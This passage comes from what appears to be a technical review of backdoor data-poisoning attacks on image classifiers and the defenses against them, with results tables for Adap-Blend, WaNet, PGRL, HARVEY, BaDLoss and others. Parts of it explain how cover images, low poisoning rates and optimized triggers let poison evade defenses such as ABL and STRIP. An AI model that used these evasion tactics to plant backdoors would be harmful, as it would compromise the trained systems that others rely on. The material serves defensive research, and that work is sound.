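Blend would need about 80 images to match Adap-Blend's ASR, based on interpolation between the first two rows. Adap-Blend uses 300, nearly four times as many. With 300 images each, Blend's ASR is 19 points higher.

For Adap-Patch, covers tripled the budget but lowered the ASR by only about one point. The versions with and without covers can't be compared at equal ASR because the one without covers already succeeded every time, and Qi and colleagues didn't test it with fewer poisons.

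WaNet alters by far the largest share of the training set. In its original form, it poisons 10% of the training images and adds a random warp to another 20%, the covers, which keep their correct labels. On CIFAR-10 that would be 5,000 poisons and 10,000 covers, or 30% of the training set. An attacker with only 150 poisons would need 300 covers to keep the same ratio of covers to poisons, but still 10,000 to keep covers at 20% of the data. It is unclear which would preserve the effect, because the original attacker controls training and applies both warps as training proceeds.

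Even without the covers, the warp trigger needs many poisoned images. Qi and colleagues had to poison 2% of the data, about 1,000 images, before WaNet reached a non-trivial attack success rate as plain data poisoning.

How much a larger budget matters depends on how much of the dataset the attacker controls. Zhu and colleagues consider an attacker who publishes the whole dataset and can change any image in it. Changing 220 extra images is little work for that attacker, though each one is another chance for someone to notice the trigger. A contributor who supplies only a few hundred images may be unable to include covers.

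### The cost on other datasets

CIFAR-10 is a favourable case for Adap-Patch. Qi and colleagues also ran their attacks on GTSRB and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images, using the same type of network throughout. Each pair gives the ASR of an ordinary attack, then that of its counterpart with covers, both without a defense.

| Dataset | Blend / Adap-Blend | Patch / Adap-Patch |
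|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.0% / 76.5% | 99.9% / 97.5% |
| GTSRB | 86.4% / 82.2% | 99.5% / 63.1% |
| Imagenette | 93.1% / 60.8% | 98.3% / 85.7% |

The loss ranges from two points to 36, and neither attack consistently loses less. The figure for Adap-Patch on GTSRB is low even though Qi and colleagues had raised its poisoning rate to 0.5% and added covers equal to another 1% of the data. BadNets reached 99.5% with the same number of poisons and no covers. They attribute the difficulty to the larger number of classes in GTSRB.

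### Clean accuracy

On CIFAR-10, the network that Qi and colleagues trained without poison classified 92.0% of clean test images correctly. Accuracy on clean images was 91.6% with Adap-Blend and 91.5% with Adap-Patch, about the same as with Blend and BadNets. Guo and colleagues found accuracy of 92% to 93% in every row of their main comparison, and 91% for Freq with covers.

The covers should have little effect on clean accuracy, because their labels are correct and they made up less than 1% of the training set in the tests by Qi and colleagues. Among the attacks on the learning-speed gap, the clear exception is the one that fills the dataset with copies of a single airplane picture. That attack lowered accuracy by several points.

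### Visibility at test time

An asymmetric trigger is more visible at test time than in training, but not necessarily more visible than an ordinary trigger. Adap-Blend's test trigger uses the same picture at the same opacity as plain Blend's, so it is no more visible at test time.

Qi and colleagues also used STRIP to filter inputs at test time, with a threshold that flagged 10% of clean images. It flagged 14.3% of Blend's triggered images and only 7.4% of Adap-Blend's, so it was no better than chance at spotting Adap-Blend.

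Adap-Patch does become more conspicuous, with two opaque patches on each test image. STRIP catches nearly all of these images, but the attacker can switch to a weaker combination of patches after training, without changing the training data. Qi and colleagues tested four combinations. The last column below is calculated from their figures and gives the share of triggered images that both fool the network and pass the filter. It is a range because the published figures don't include how many of the flagged images would have fooled the network.

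| Test trigger | ASR | Images that STRIP flags | Succeed and pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pair of patches | 97.5% | 99.0% | 0–1% |
| A different pair | 86.5% | 70.0% | 17–30% |
| Standard pair, partly transparent | 59.7% | 35.0% | 25–60% |
| One patch | 25.6% | 5.3% | 20–26% |

The trigger with the highest ASR is the worst choice if the victim filters inputs. Even a single patch, which fails three times out of four, would get more attacks through.

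Every attack has to be more visible to work on larger pictures. On Imagenette, the small BadNets patch didn't work at all, and Qi and colleagues had to replace the blended picture with random noise for both Blend and Adap-Blend. Slow learning can't explain that. But Adap-Patch had to be more visible still, with patches that were fully opaque even in the training images.

### Knowledge of the victim

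Weak triggers and covers require no knowledge of the victim's network. But the attacker has to choose the ratio of covers to poisons without knowing which defense it will face, and can't be sure how well the network will learn the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch had an ASR of 96.4% in a MobileNet-V2, close to the result in the main experiments, but only 63.6% in a VGG-16.

Choosing which images to poison takes more knowledge. He and colleagues assume an attacker who has the clean training set and trains a surrogate model on it. The attacker then poisons images to which the surrogate gives similar probabilities for the true class and the target class. A ship that looks slightly like a cat would be a good candidate if the target class is "cat". They compared this method with random selection at a poisoning rate of 0.2%.

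| Attack | Images to poison | ASR without defense | ASR after ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Random | 99.9% | 16.8% |
| BadNets | Near the boundary | 93.6% | 31.3% |
| Blend | Random | 89.7% | 57.2% |
| Blend | Near the boundary | 86.5% | 65.7% |

The attacker loses three to six points if the victim uses no defense and gains nine to fifteen if the victim runs ABL. He et al. designed the method to hide poison among the features of the target class and don't report training losses, so the gain may not come from slower learning. The gain also depends on the surrogate. When the victim trained a VGG16 and the surrogate was still a ResNet-18, the gain against ABL was nine points for BadNets and only one for Blend.

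Attacks that optimize the poison's loss need a surrogate as well, and the slow learning may not carry over from it to the victim's network. After covers failed with Freq, Guo and colleagues turned to optimization and assumed an attacker who knows the defense, the training data and the architecture. This attacker trains a generator to make triggers that PGRL can't separate from clean images. With 5% poison, the ASR was 66% after PGRL.

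However, the same triggers also had a 64% success rate against a network that PGRL had trained on unpoisoned data. The attacker's full knowledge of the victim had made poisoning almost unnecessary, adding only two percentage points to the success rate. Guo and colleagues concluded that the attack had become closer to an adversarial example, an input altered to fool a model that need not have a backdoor.

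### Does evasion have to cost anything?

If Li and colleagues are right that a trigger has to be easy to learn, hiding from ABL should lower the attack success rate (ASR) or require more changes to the images. Both happened with Adap-Blend.

In the test by Guo and colleagues, the plain patch at a 0.3% poisoning rate escaped ABL's ranking with 2,350 fewer poisoned images than the patch at 5% and an ASR only one point lower. Adap-Blend at 5% also escaped, but its ASR was 82%, and it used as many poisoned images as the patch at 5%, plus an unknown number of cover images. The attacker therefore gave up less in this test by lowering the poisoning rate than by using Adap-Blend.

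Using few poisoned images helped the attacker less, though, because the network still tended to learn the patch before the clean images, and a defense that searches more of the ranking could find it. Small numbers don't hide the patch from cluster-based defenses either. In Qi and colleagues' tests, SPECTRE removed all 150 BadNets poisons and cut the attack success rate from 99.9% to 0.8%.

The result also comes from one dataset, one architecture and one configuration of ABL. With other settings, ABL caught 14% of the BadNets poisons in tests by Qi and colleagues, compared with 2% of the patched images here, and it removed most of the BadNets backdoor in tests by He and colleagues. Patching a few images is therefore an easy way to evade some versions of ABL, but it works poorly against others.

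This narrow basis is common in the field. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that more than 73% of the defenses were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. About 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet benchmark. When they reran a selection of the defenses under harder conditions, the results were substantially worse than the published ones. An attack's drawbacks may change just as much under different conditions, as Adap-Patch's losses on GTSRB suggest.

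### Attack success after the defense

An attacker who expects a defense cares about the ASR after the defense has run, much more than the ASR in an undefended network. The two can rank attacks in opposite orders. In the tests by He and colleagues, randomly placed BadNets poison had an ASR 10 points higher than Blend's without a defense, but 40 points lower after ABL. Adap-Blend's ASR was 23 points lower than that of BadNets without a defense, but 68 points higher after SPECTRE.

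The ASR can be higher with a defense than without one. Without a defense, Adap-Blend reached 51% at the 0.3% poisoning rate. When Guo and colleagues trained with only the component of PGRL that flags images by their features, the ASR was above 82%. One possible reason is that this component makes the network unlearn suspicious images, some of which may have been covers. The training procedure also differed in other ways that could have strengthened the backdoor.

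For the attacks that matter most here, papers often don't report the ASR that remains after defense. Guo and colleagues report that ABL and the other speed-based defenses held the ASR of the patch and Freq attacks below 10% at the 5% poisoning rate. For the 0.3% rate, they plot the results and write that performance drops significantly, but don't give the numbers. Qi and colleagues report how much poison ABL isolated but not the remaining ASR.

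He and colleagues report an ASR of about 5% after ABL for Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, which would mean that covers weaken the attack without protecting it from ABL. But these rows call for caution, because all eight of the other figures they give for the two attacks, under random poisoning of a ResNet-18, match figures that Qi and colleagues had published for a smaller network. Two of those eight appear as ASRs after STRIP in one paper and as the share of poison that STRIP removed in the other. The ABL results do not appear in the earlier paper and may well be new measurements, but the undefended ASRs beside them probably don't independently confirm how much covers weaken the attack.

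## Which defenses still work when poison is learned slowly?

ABL fails when a network learns the poison late, because it isolates only the samples with the lowest early losses. But late learning is also unusual, so a defender can look for it. PGRL, the defense by Guo and colleagues, does this and has the most consistent results against Adap-Blend in their comparison. HARVEY and Trapping and Removing (TR) instead widen whatever learning-speed gap remains, but they were not tested against Adap-Blend in the papers that introduced them. BaDLoss flags samples that the network learns unusually slowly as well as unusually fast. A few other defenses don't depend on early loss.

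### Using the reversed order

Label consistency verification (LCV), one of PGRL's two components, averages the features of each class's ten trusted images to make a prototype for that class. It then trains only on images whose label matches the class with the nearest prototype. This works when the network learns the clean classes first, as it does with Adap-Blend, because a poisoned image of a ship then stays close to the ship prototype.

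Early in training, nearly all images can lie closest to the same prototype, which would make the network train on a single class. To avoid this, LCV treats the classes as about equally common and spreads its assignments across them. When Guo and colleagues removed this step in a test with the plain patch, PGRL's clean accuracy fell from 92% to 16% and the ASR rose from 1% to 99%. For very unbalanced datasets, they suggest using the class proportions in the training labels instead.

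The other component, feature weighting, compares each image's features with those of the trusted images with the same label. The closest 90% of the training set gets a weight of 1. The weights of the rest fall towards −1 as their distance increases, and a negative weight makes the network unlearn the image until it no longer predicts that label.

Each pair below gives the share of poisoned images that a method caught, then the share of clean images it wrongly flagged.

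| Method | Patch, 5% | Patch, 0.3% | Adap-Blend, 5% | Adap-Blend, 0.3% | Freq, 5% | Freq, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCV alone | 1% / 1% | 5% / 2% | 98% / 2% | 95% / 1% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 1% |
| Feature weighting alone | 98% / 2% | 99% / 1% | 99% / 2% | 7% / 1% | 91% / 2% | 97% / 2% |
| PGRL | 99% / 2% | 100% / 3% | 96% / 3% | 86% / 2% | 93% / 3% | 93% / 3% |

LCV alone is nearly useless against the plain patch, because without covers the network learns the trigger early and the false labels look correct. Freq is a clean-label attack, so it has no false labels for LCV to detect.

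With both components, the ASR stayed below 2% and clean accuracy above 91% in all six tests. But the combination can be worse at detection than LCV alone. Of 150 Adap-Blend poisons, PGRL missed about 21 and LCV alone missed seven or eight, perhaps because the feature weighting made the network unlearn some covers.

### The attacker's bind

In PGRL, the feature weighting detects poisoned images used without covers because their features are unusual. Adding covers makes the features look more normal, but the network learns the clean classes first and LCV detects the false labels. A clean-label attack avoids LCV, but when Guo and colleagues added covers to hide its features, the backdoor barely formed.

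The dilemma may be weaker between these extremes. An attacker could use enough covers to blur the features, but too few to delay learning much. With 50 covers for 150 poisons, the loss in the toy model settles at 0.29, low enough for the network to fit the poison early. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, the same numbers hid some of Adap-Blend's poison from SPECTRE. SPECTRE differs from PGRL's feature weighting, so this only hints that both components might miss part of such an attack. Guo and colleagues don't report how PGRL's results change with the number of covers, and they don't test Adap-Blend's faint fragments without covers.

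PGRL kept the attack success rate at or below 2% against four more attacks at a 5% poisoning rate, including WaNet and an attack on speech recognition with an ultrasonic trigger. On ImageNet images with a plain patch, it reduced the rate from 97% to 1% and lowered clean accuracy by only one point.

### What the trusted images have to provide

Someone can check a hundred trusted images by hand, but a dataset with 1,000 classes would need 10,000 at the same number per class. Checking the labels may also not be enough, because a clean-label poison with a faint trigger would pass. If such an image entered the trusted set, the feature weighting could treat similar poisons as normal images.

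Guo and colleagues also reduced the trusted set to one image per class. PGRL still caught 99% of the poison, but it flagged 7% of the clean images, and clean accuracy fell to 87%. However, they ran this test on the plain patch, where PGRL relies mostly on feature weighting. Detecting Adap-Blend with little poison depends on LCV, and with this trusted set, each LCV prototype would be based on a single image.

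PGRL also relies on data augmentation, which creates altered copies of an image by cropping, rotating or recolouring it. It makes six copies of each image and decides its class by a vote over the predictions for those copies. With only one copy, PGRL flagged 31% of the clean images and accuracy fell to 67%, although the ASR stayed at 1%.

### The adaptive attack on PGRL

The attack that Guo and colleagues optimized against PGRL worked largely without poisoning. In each round of designing the attack, PGRL trains a network on data poisoned with the current trigger. The attacker then changes the trigger generator so that triggered images get features close to the target class average. LCV accepts the poisoned images because they are correctly labeled images of real cats. Their features also look ordinary, which is meant to defeat the feature weighting.

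The generator also has to move images of ships and frogs towards the average cat, or the trigger would fail at test time. A perturbation that does this can make a network misclassify images even if the network was never trained on the trigger.

| Training method | ASR after clean training | ASR after 5% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63% | 71% |
| PGRL | 64% | 66% |

Poisoning raised the attack's success rate by eight points without a defense and by two with PGRL. PGRL may therefore have suppressed most of the poison's effect, although these are small differences between separate runs. No method of removing poison could prevent the successes that don't depend on poisoning, because the trigger also acts as an adversarial example.

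### Enlarging a small gap

HARVEY, introduced in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, needs no trusted images. It tries to build a model that knows the backdoor and little else, then uses that model to find the poison. It measures how well a model fits a sample with the reverse cross-entropy, which for a single label reduces to

C × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the sample's label and C is a constant. Ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit, but this loss always lies between zero and C. HARVEY can therefore split the data at C/2, or p = 0.5, without estimating how much poison there is.

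HARVEY first trains a model normally for 20 epochs. It then treats the half of the data with the lowest loss as suspicious and starts a fresh reference model. In each of 20 rounds, it trains this model on the suspicious samples, makes it briefly unlearn the others, and splits the whole dataset again. The next round trains only on the half of the new suspicious set that the model fits best.

By the end, the reference model gives such low loss to samples with the target label that it also flags many real cats. HARVEY recovers these with the reference model from the first round, which still responds to ordinary image content. It then trains the final network on all the samples it has classified as clean.

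On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 10% poison, HARVEY detected at least 98.5% of the poisoned images in each of six attacks and kept the ASR below 1.3%. WaNet is the most relevant of the six because Huang and colleagues found its poison hard to distinguish by early loss. HARVEY cut its ASR from 99.92% to 1.22%, while ABL left it at 55.81% and CBD at 32.73%. HARVEY also discarded about 2,400 clean images, but clean accuracy did not fall.

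Unlearning the presumed clean samples is essential. Without it, WaNet's ASR was 8.14% and clean accuracy dropped from 93.56% to 80.89%.

### Would HARVEY find Adap-Blend?

The WaNet test included covers equal to 20% of the dataset, but the exact warp still distinguishes the poison from them. Once HARVEY has enough poison among its suspects, the reference model can learn that rule. It can't learn such a rule with Adap-Blend, because the covers are random. Input-Aware, the other attack in the paper that might involve covers, also gives each image its own pattern.

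Adap-Blend could make HARVEY's first split wrong. The Victim and Beneficiary method, which also uses early learning to find poison, flagged nearly half of the clean images but only about 12 of Adap-Blend's 150 poisoned ones. If HARVEY's first split were similar, its reference model would unlearn the unflagged images, including nearly all the poison, and become worse at recognizing the backdoor with each round. The final network would then train on the poison and lose many easy clean images.

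HARVEY might avoid this if its longer first stage gives the network time to memorize the poison. It also trains without data augmentation until the final stage, which should make memorization easier. A test on Adap-Blend would settle the question, starting with a measurement of the share of poison in the initial suspicious half.

### A branch that absorbs the backdoor

TR trains a shallow side branch that runs from the input straight to the classifier, parallel to the main network. The trigger is simpler than the features of a cat or a ship, so the side branch should learn it first. TR later deletes this branch. The method requires no trusted images.

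Zhu and colleagues tracked how strongly each of the two branches' scores affected the loss. The effects were about equal at the start. On BadNets poison, the side branch's effect became more than 20 times the other branch's within six epochs, and for SIG the ratio exceeded 1,000. The ratio stayed close to one on clean images.

The early advantage doesn't last, because the main network also learns the backdoor if training continues unchanged. TR therefore adds four terms to the training objective. Two push the branches towards different features and different predictions. The other two keep the side branch on the course it took in earlier epochs and the main network away from that course.

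TR also weights the two predictions for each image by entropy, giving more weight to the less certain branch. This lets the main network learn easy clean images that the side branch learned first. With equal fixed weights, TR still removed the BadNets backdoor, but clean accuracy fell to 82% because deleting the side branch also removed some of what the model had learned from clean images.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, TR reduced the average ASR of ten attacks from 94.54% to 0.44%, and clean accuracy fell by about one point. The ten attacks did not include Adap-Blend, but they did include WaNet and Input-Aware, with covers equal to 20% and 10% of the dataset respectively. TR was most fragile against these two. The next table shows the ASR after TR with different side branches on a smaller network, WRN-16-1.

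| Side branch | BadNets | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0.00% | 81.71% | 86.34% |
| Two blocks | 0.00% | 1.33% | 1.06% |
| Two blocks, no attention | 0.00% | 81.41% | 88.08% |
| Three blocks | 0.01% or less | 80.41% | 65.16% |

Attention here means a small layer that emphasizes the parts of an image most useful for the prediction. A weak side branch can't reliably learn the more complex triggers. A larger branch learns the Input-Aware trigger quickly, but its predictions then become so confident that the weighting shifts the poisoned images to the main network, which learns the backdoor too. Removing any one of the four extra terms left both attacks with an attack success rate of at least 65%.

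Zhu and colleagues recommend building the branch in proportion to the main network and adjusting it for new attacks. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, and clean accuracy hardly differed between the branches that worked and those that failed. For WaNet, clean accuracy was between 88.0% and 88.9% with all four branches.

Random covers could be harder still for TR. A shallow branch has no simple rule for separating Adap-Blend's poisons from its covers, and the deeper main network may be better at memorizing individual images. The main network could then learn the part of the backdoor that the branch missed. This is an inference from how TR works, but TR's failures on WaNet with the wrong branch make it plausible.

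### Comparing whole loss curves

A defender who doesn't know whether a network will learn the poison quickly or slowly can look for both. *Protecting against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) introduced BaDLoss, which records every sample's loss after each epoch of a shortened training run. On CIFAR-10, this gives each image a curve of 30 values. BaDLoss compares each curve with those of 250 trusted images and scores it by its average logarithmic distance from the 50 nearest. It then discards the 40% of the training set with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

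The direction of the difference doesn't matter, so a patched image can get a high score whether its loss falls in the first epoch or stays high for 20 epochs. For Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimized trigger, the poison's average loss on CIFAR-10 was above that of clean images until epoch 10 and below it afterwards. A defense that checked the loss only once would reach opposite conclusions at epoch 5 and epoch 20.

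Alex and colleagues tested seven attacks without covers on CIFAR-10, first separately and then all at once. The poison from all seven attacks combined made up about 8% of the dataset. In the separate tests, the average ASR was 79.20% without a defense, 81.34% with ABL and 4.02% with BaDLoss.

ABL can also fail when several backdoors are installed at once, because the poison that the network learns fastest can fill the isolated set, so ABL misses the rest. An attacker could exploit this by adding an easily learned backdoor to protect a slower one. With all seven attacks in the CIFAR-10 training set, BaDLoss left an average ASR of 7.98%, compared with 63.44% for the other defenses.

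BaDLoss also discards clean data. It removes 20,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and in the single-attack tests average clean accuracy fell from 91.89% to 85.05%. A defender can discard fewer images, but more poison may remain. Results also varied between datasets. On the traffic signs of GTSRB, BaDLoss had an average ASR of 32.70% in the single-attack tests, and Neural Cleanse did better at 9.72%. BaDLoss did not lower the ASR of SIG's wave pattern there, which was 60.70% with the defense and 56.95% without it.

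### Poison that learns at a normal pace

An attacker could try to evade BaDLoss by making the poison's loss curve resemble that of clean images. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right poisoning rate might achieve this. They found that networks learned a blended noise trigger more easily than clean images at high poisoning rates and less easily at low ones. At some rate in between, the loss curves of poisoned and clean images may be hard to tell apart.

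They consider an optimized version of this attack impractical because every change to the trigger would require another training run. That argument is less convincing for small datasets. Zhu and colleagues trained a WRN-16-1 on CIFAR-10 in less than 18 minutes, so an attacker could try several poisoning rates in an afternoon. The attacker's harder problem is that BaDLoss compares individual curves, so matching the average would not help much if each poisoned image still had an unusual curve. A match on the attacker's surrogate also might not carry over to the victim's network.

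Covers might make the poison's loss curve match those of trusted images without any optimization. If they hold the poison's loss near 0.69, as in the toy model, its curve could resemble those of difficult photographs, which also keep a high loss for many epochs. A poisoned image's curve only has to resemble those of the 50 nearest trusted images, which could all be difficult ones.

Covers would have unusual curves too, because the network also struggles to fit their labels. If BaDLoss discarded more covers than poisons, fewer covers would counteract the remaining poison in the new network, and the backdoor could become stronger. Alex and colleagues don't test this case, so their results show that BaDLoss can catch some slow poison, but not that it can catch Adap-Blend.

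### Removing or scrambling the labels

Three other defenses that Guo and colleagues compared don't assume that a model learns the poison first during ordinary training. The first number in each pair is again the share of poison caught, and the second is the share of clean images flagged.

| Defense | Patch, 5% | Adap-Blend, 5% | Adap-Blend, 0.3% | Freq, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBD | 99% / 47% | 97% / 47% | 100% / 50% | 30% / 51% |
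| Confusion training | 100% / 23% | 91% / 62% | 64% / 69% | 100% / 56% |
| EBD | 100% / 8% | 29% / 27% | 21% / 19% | 30% / 18% |

DBD first learns image features without using any labels, so a poisoned image of a ship should end up near other ships whatever its label. It then trains a classifier on those features, where the false label "cat" is hard to fit and the poison has a high loss. DBD keeps the labels on the half of the data with the lowest loss and uses the other half without labels. In effect, DBD itself makes poison slower to learn than clean data, whether or not the attack contains covers.

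This explains why DBD works against Adap-Blend but fails against Freq, whose labels are correct. Freq still had an ASR above 89% after DBD. DBD is also slow, since learning the features takes 1,000 epochs. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, it took about 19 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with about half an hour for ordinary training.

DBD's results on simpler attacks conflict. Against plain Blend on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and 10% poison, Zhu and colleagues measured an ASR of 3.78% after DBD. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports 99.91%, with only 42% of the poison in the half that DBD treated as suspect. One possible cause of the higher ASR is that the label-free features had encoded the blended picture, which would have made the poisoned images easy to recognize as a group. DBD's success against Adap-Blend may therefore depend on the details of the trigger and the training.

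Confusion training, which several of Adap-Blend's designers helped develop, first trains a network normally for 100 epochs, long enough for it to learn even slow poison. It then continues training on trusted images with random labels, which disrupts the network's ability to recognize real objects such as cats and ships. The link between the trigger and the target label should survive, so the method flags the samples whose labels the network still predicts.

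Confusion training's weakness is the amount of trusted data it needs. In tests by Guo and colleagues, confusion training with 2,000 trusted images caught nearly all the poison and flagged almost no clean images, and the ASR stayed below 9%. With 100 trusted images, the number PGRL uses, it flagged a larger share of clean images than of poisoned ones at Adap-Blend's lower poisoning rate. Clean accuracy against Adap-Blend also fell below 80%.

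EBD flags images whose features change unusually under rotation, cropping or recolouring. This catches triggers such as a small patch in the corner, but Adap-Blend's trigger survives these changes about as well as normal image content does. EBD flagged similar shares of poisoned and clean images, so a defense that doesn't rely on learning speed can still fail against poison that is learned slowly.

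### Following an input through the layers

*TED-LaST*, the defense by Mo and colleagues, examines a network after training, so it doesn't matter how early the network learned the trigger. It compares an input with trusted samples at every layer. If the network classifies an image as a cat, for example, *TED-LaST* ranks the samples at each layer by how similar their internal features are to the image's, and records the rank of the first cat.

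For a real cat, another cat should rank near the top at most layers. A ship with a trigger may resemble other ships in the early layers and move towards the cats only in later ones, so its sequence of ranks differs. The original method, TED, compares an input's sequence with those of normal inputs. Covers and weak triggers can make the difference smaller, so *TED-LaST* analyzes each predicted class separately and gives some layers more weight than others.

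Mo and colleagues report that the method detects Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch and a stronger attack they built by combining covers, slow release and several target classes. The defender needs trusted samples from every class, and triggered inputs have to take a different path through the network from normal ones. An attack that made a triggered image of a ship resemble a cat from the first layers onwards would remove that difference, but it would probably have to change the image much more. Detecting triggered inputs also doesn't repair the network, so the defender has to keep checking inputs for as long as the model is in use.
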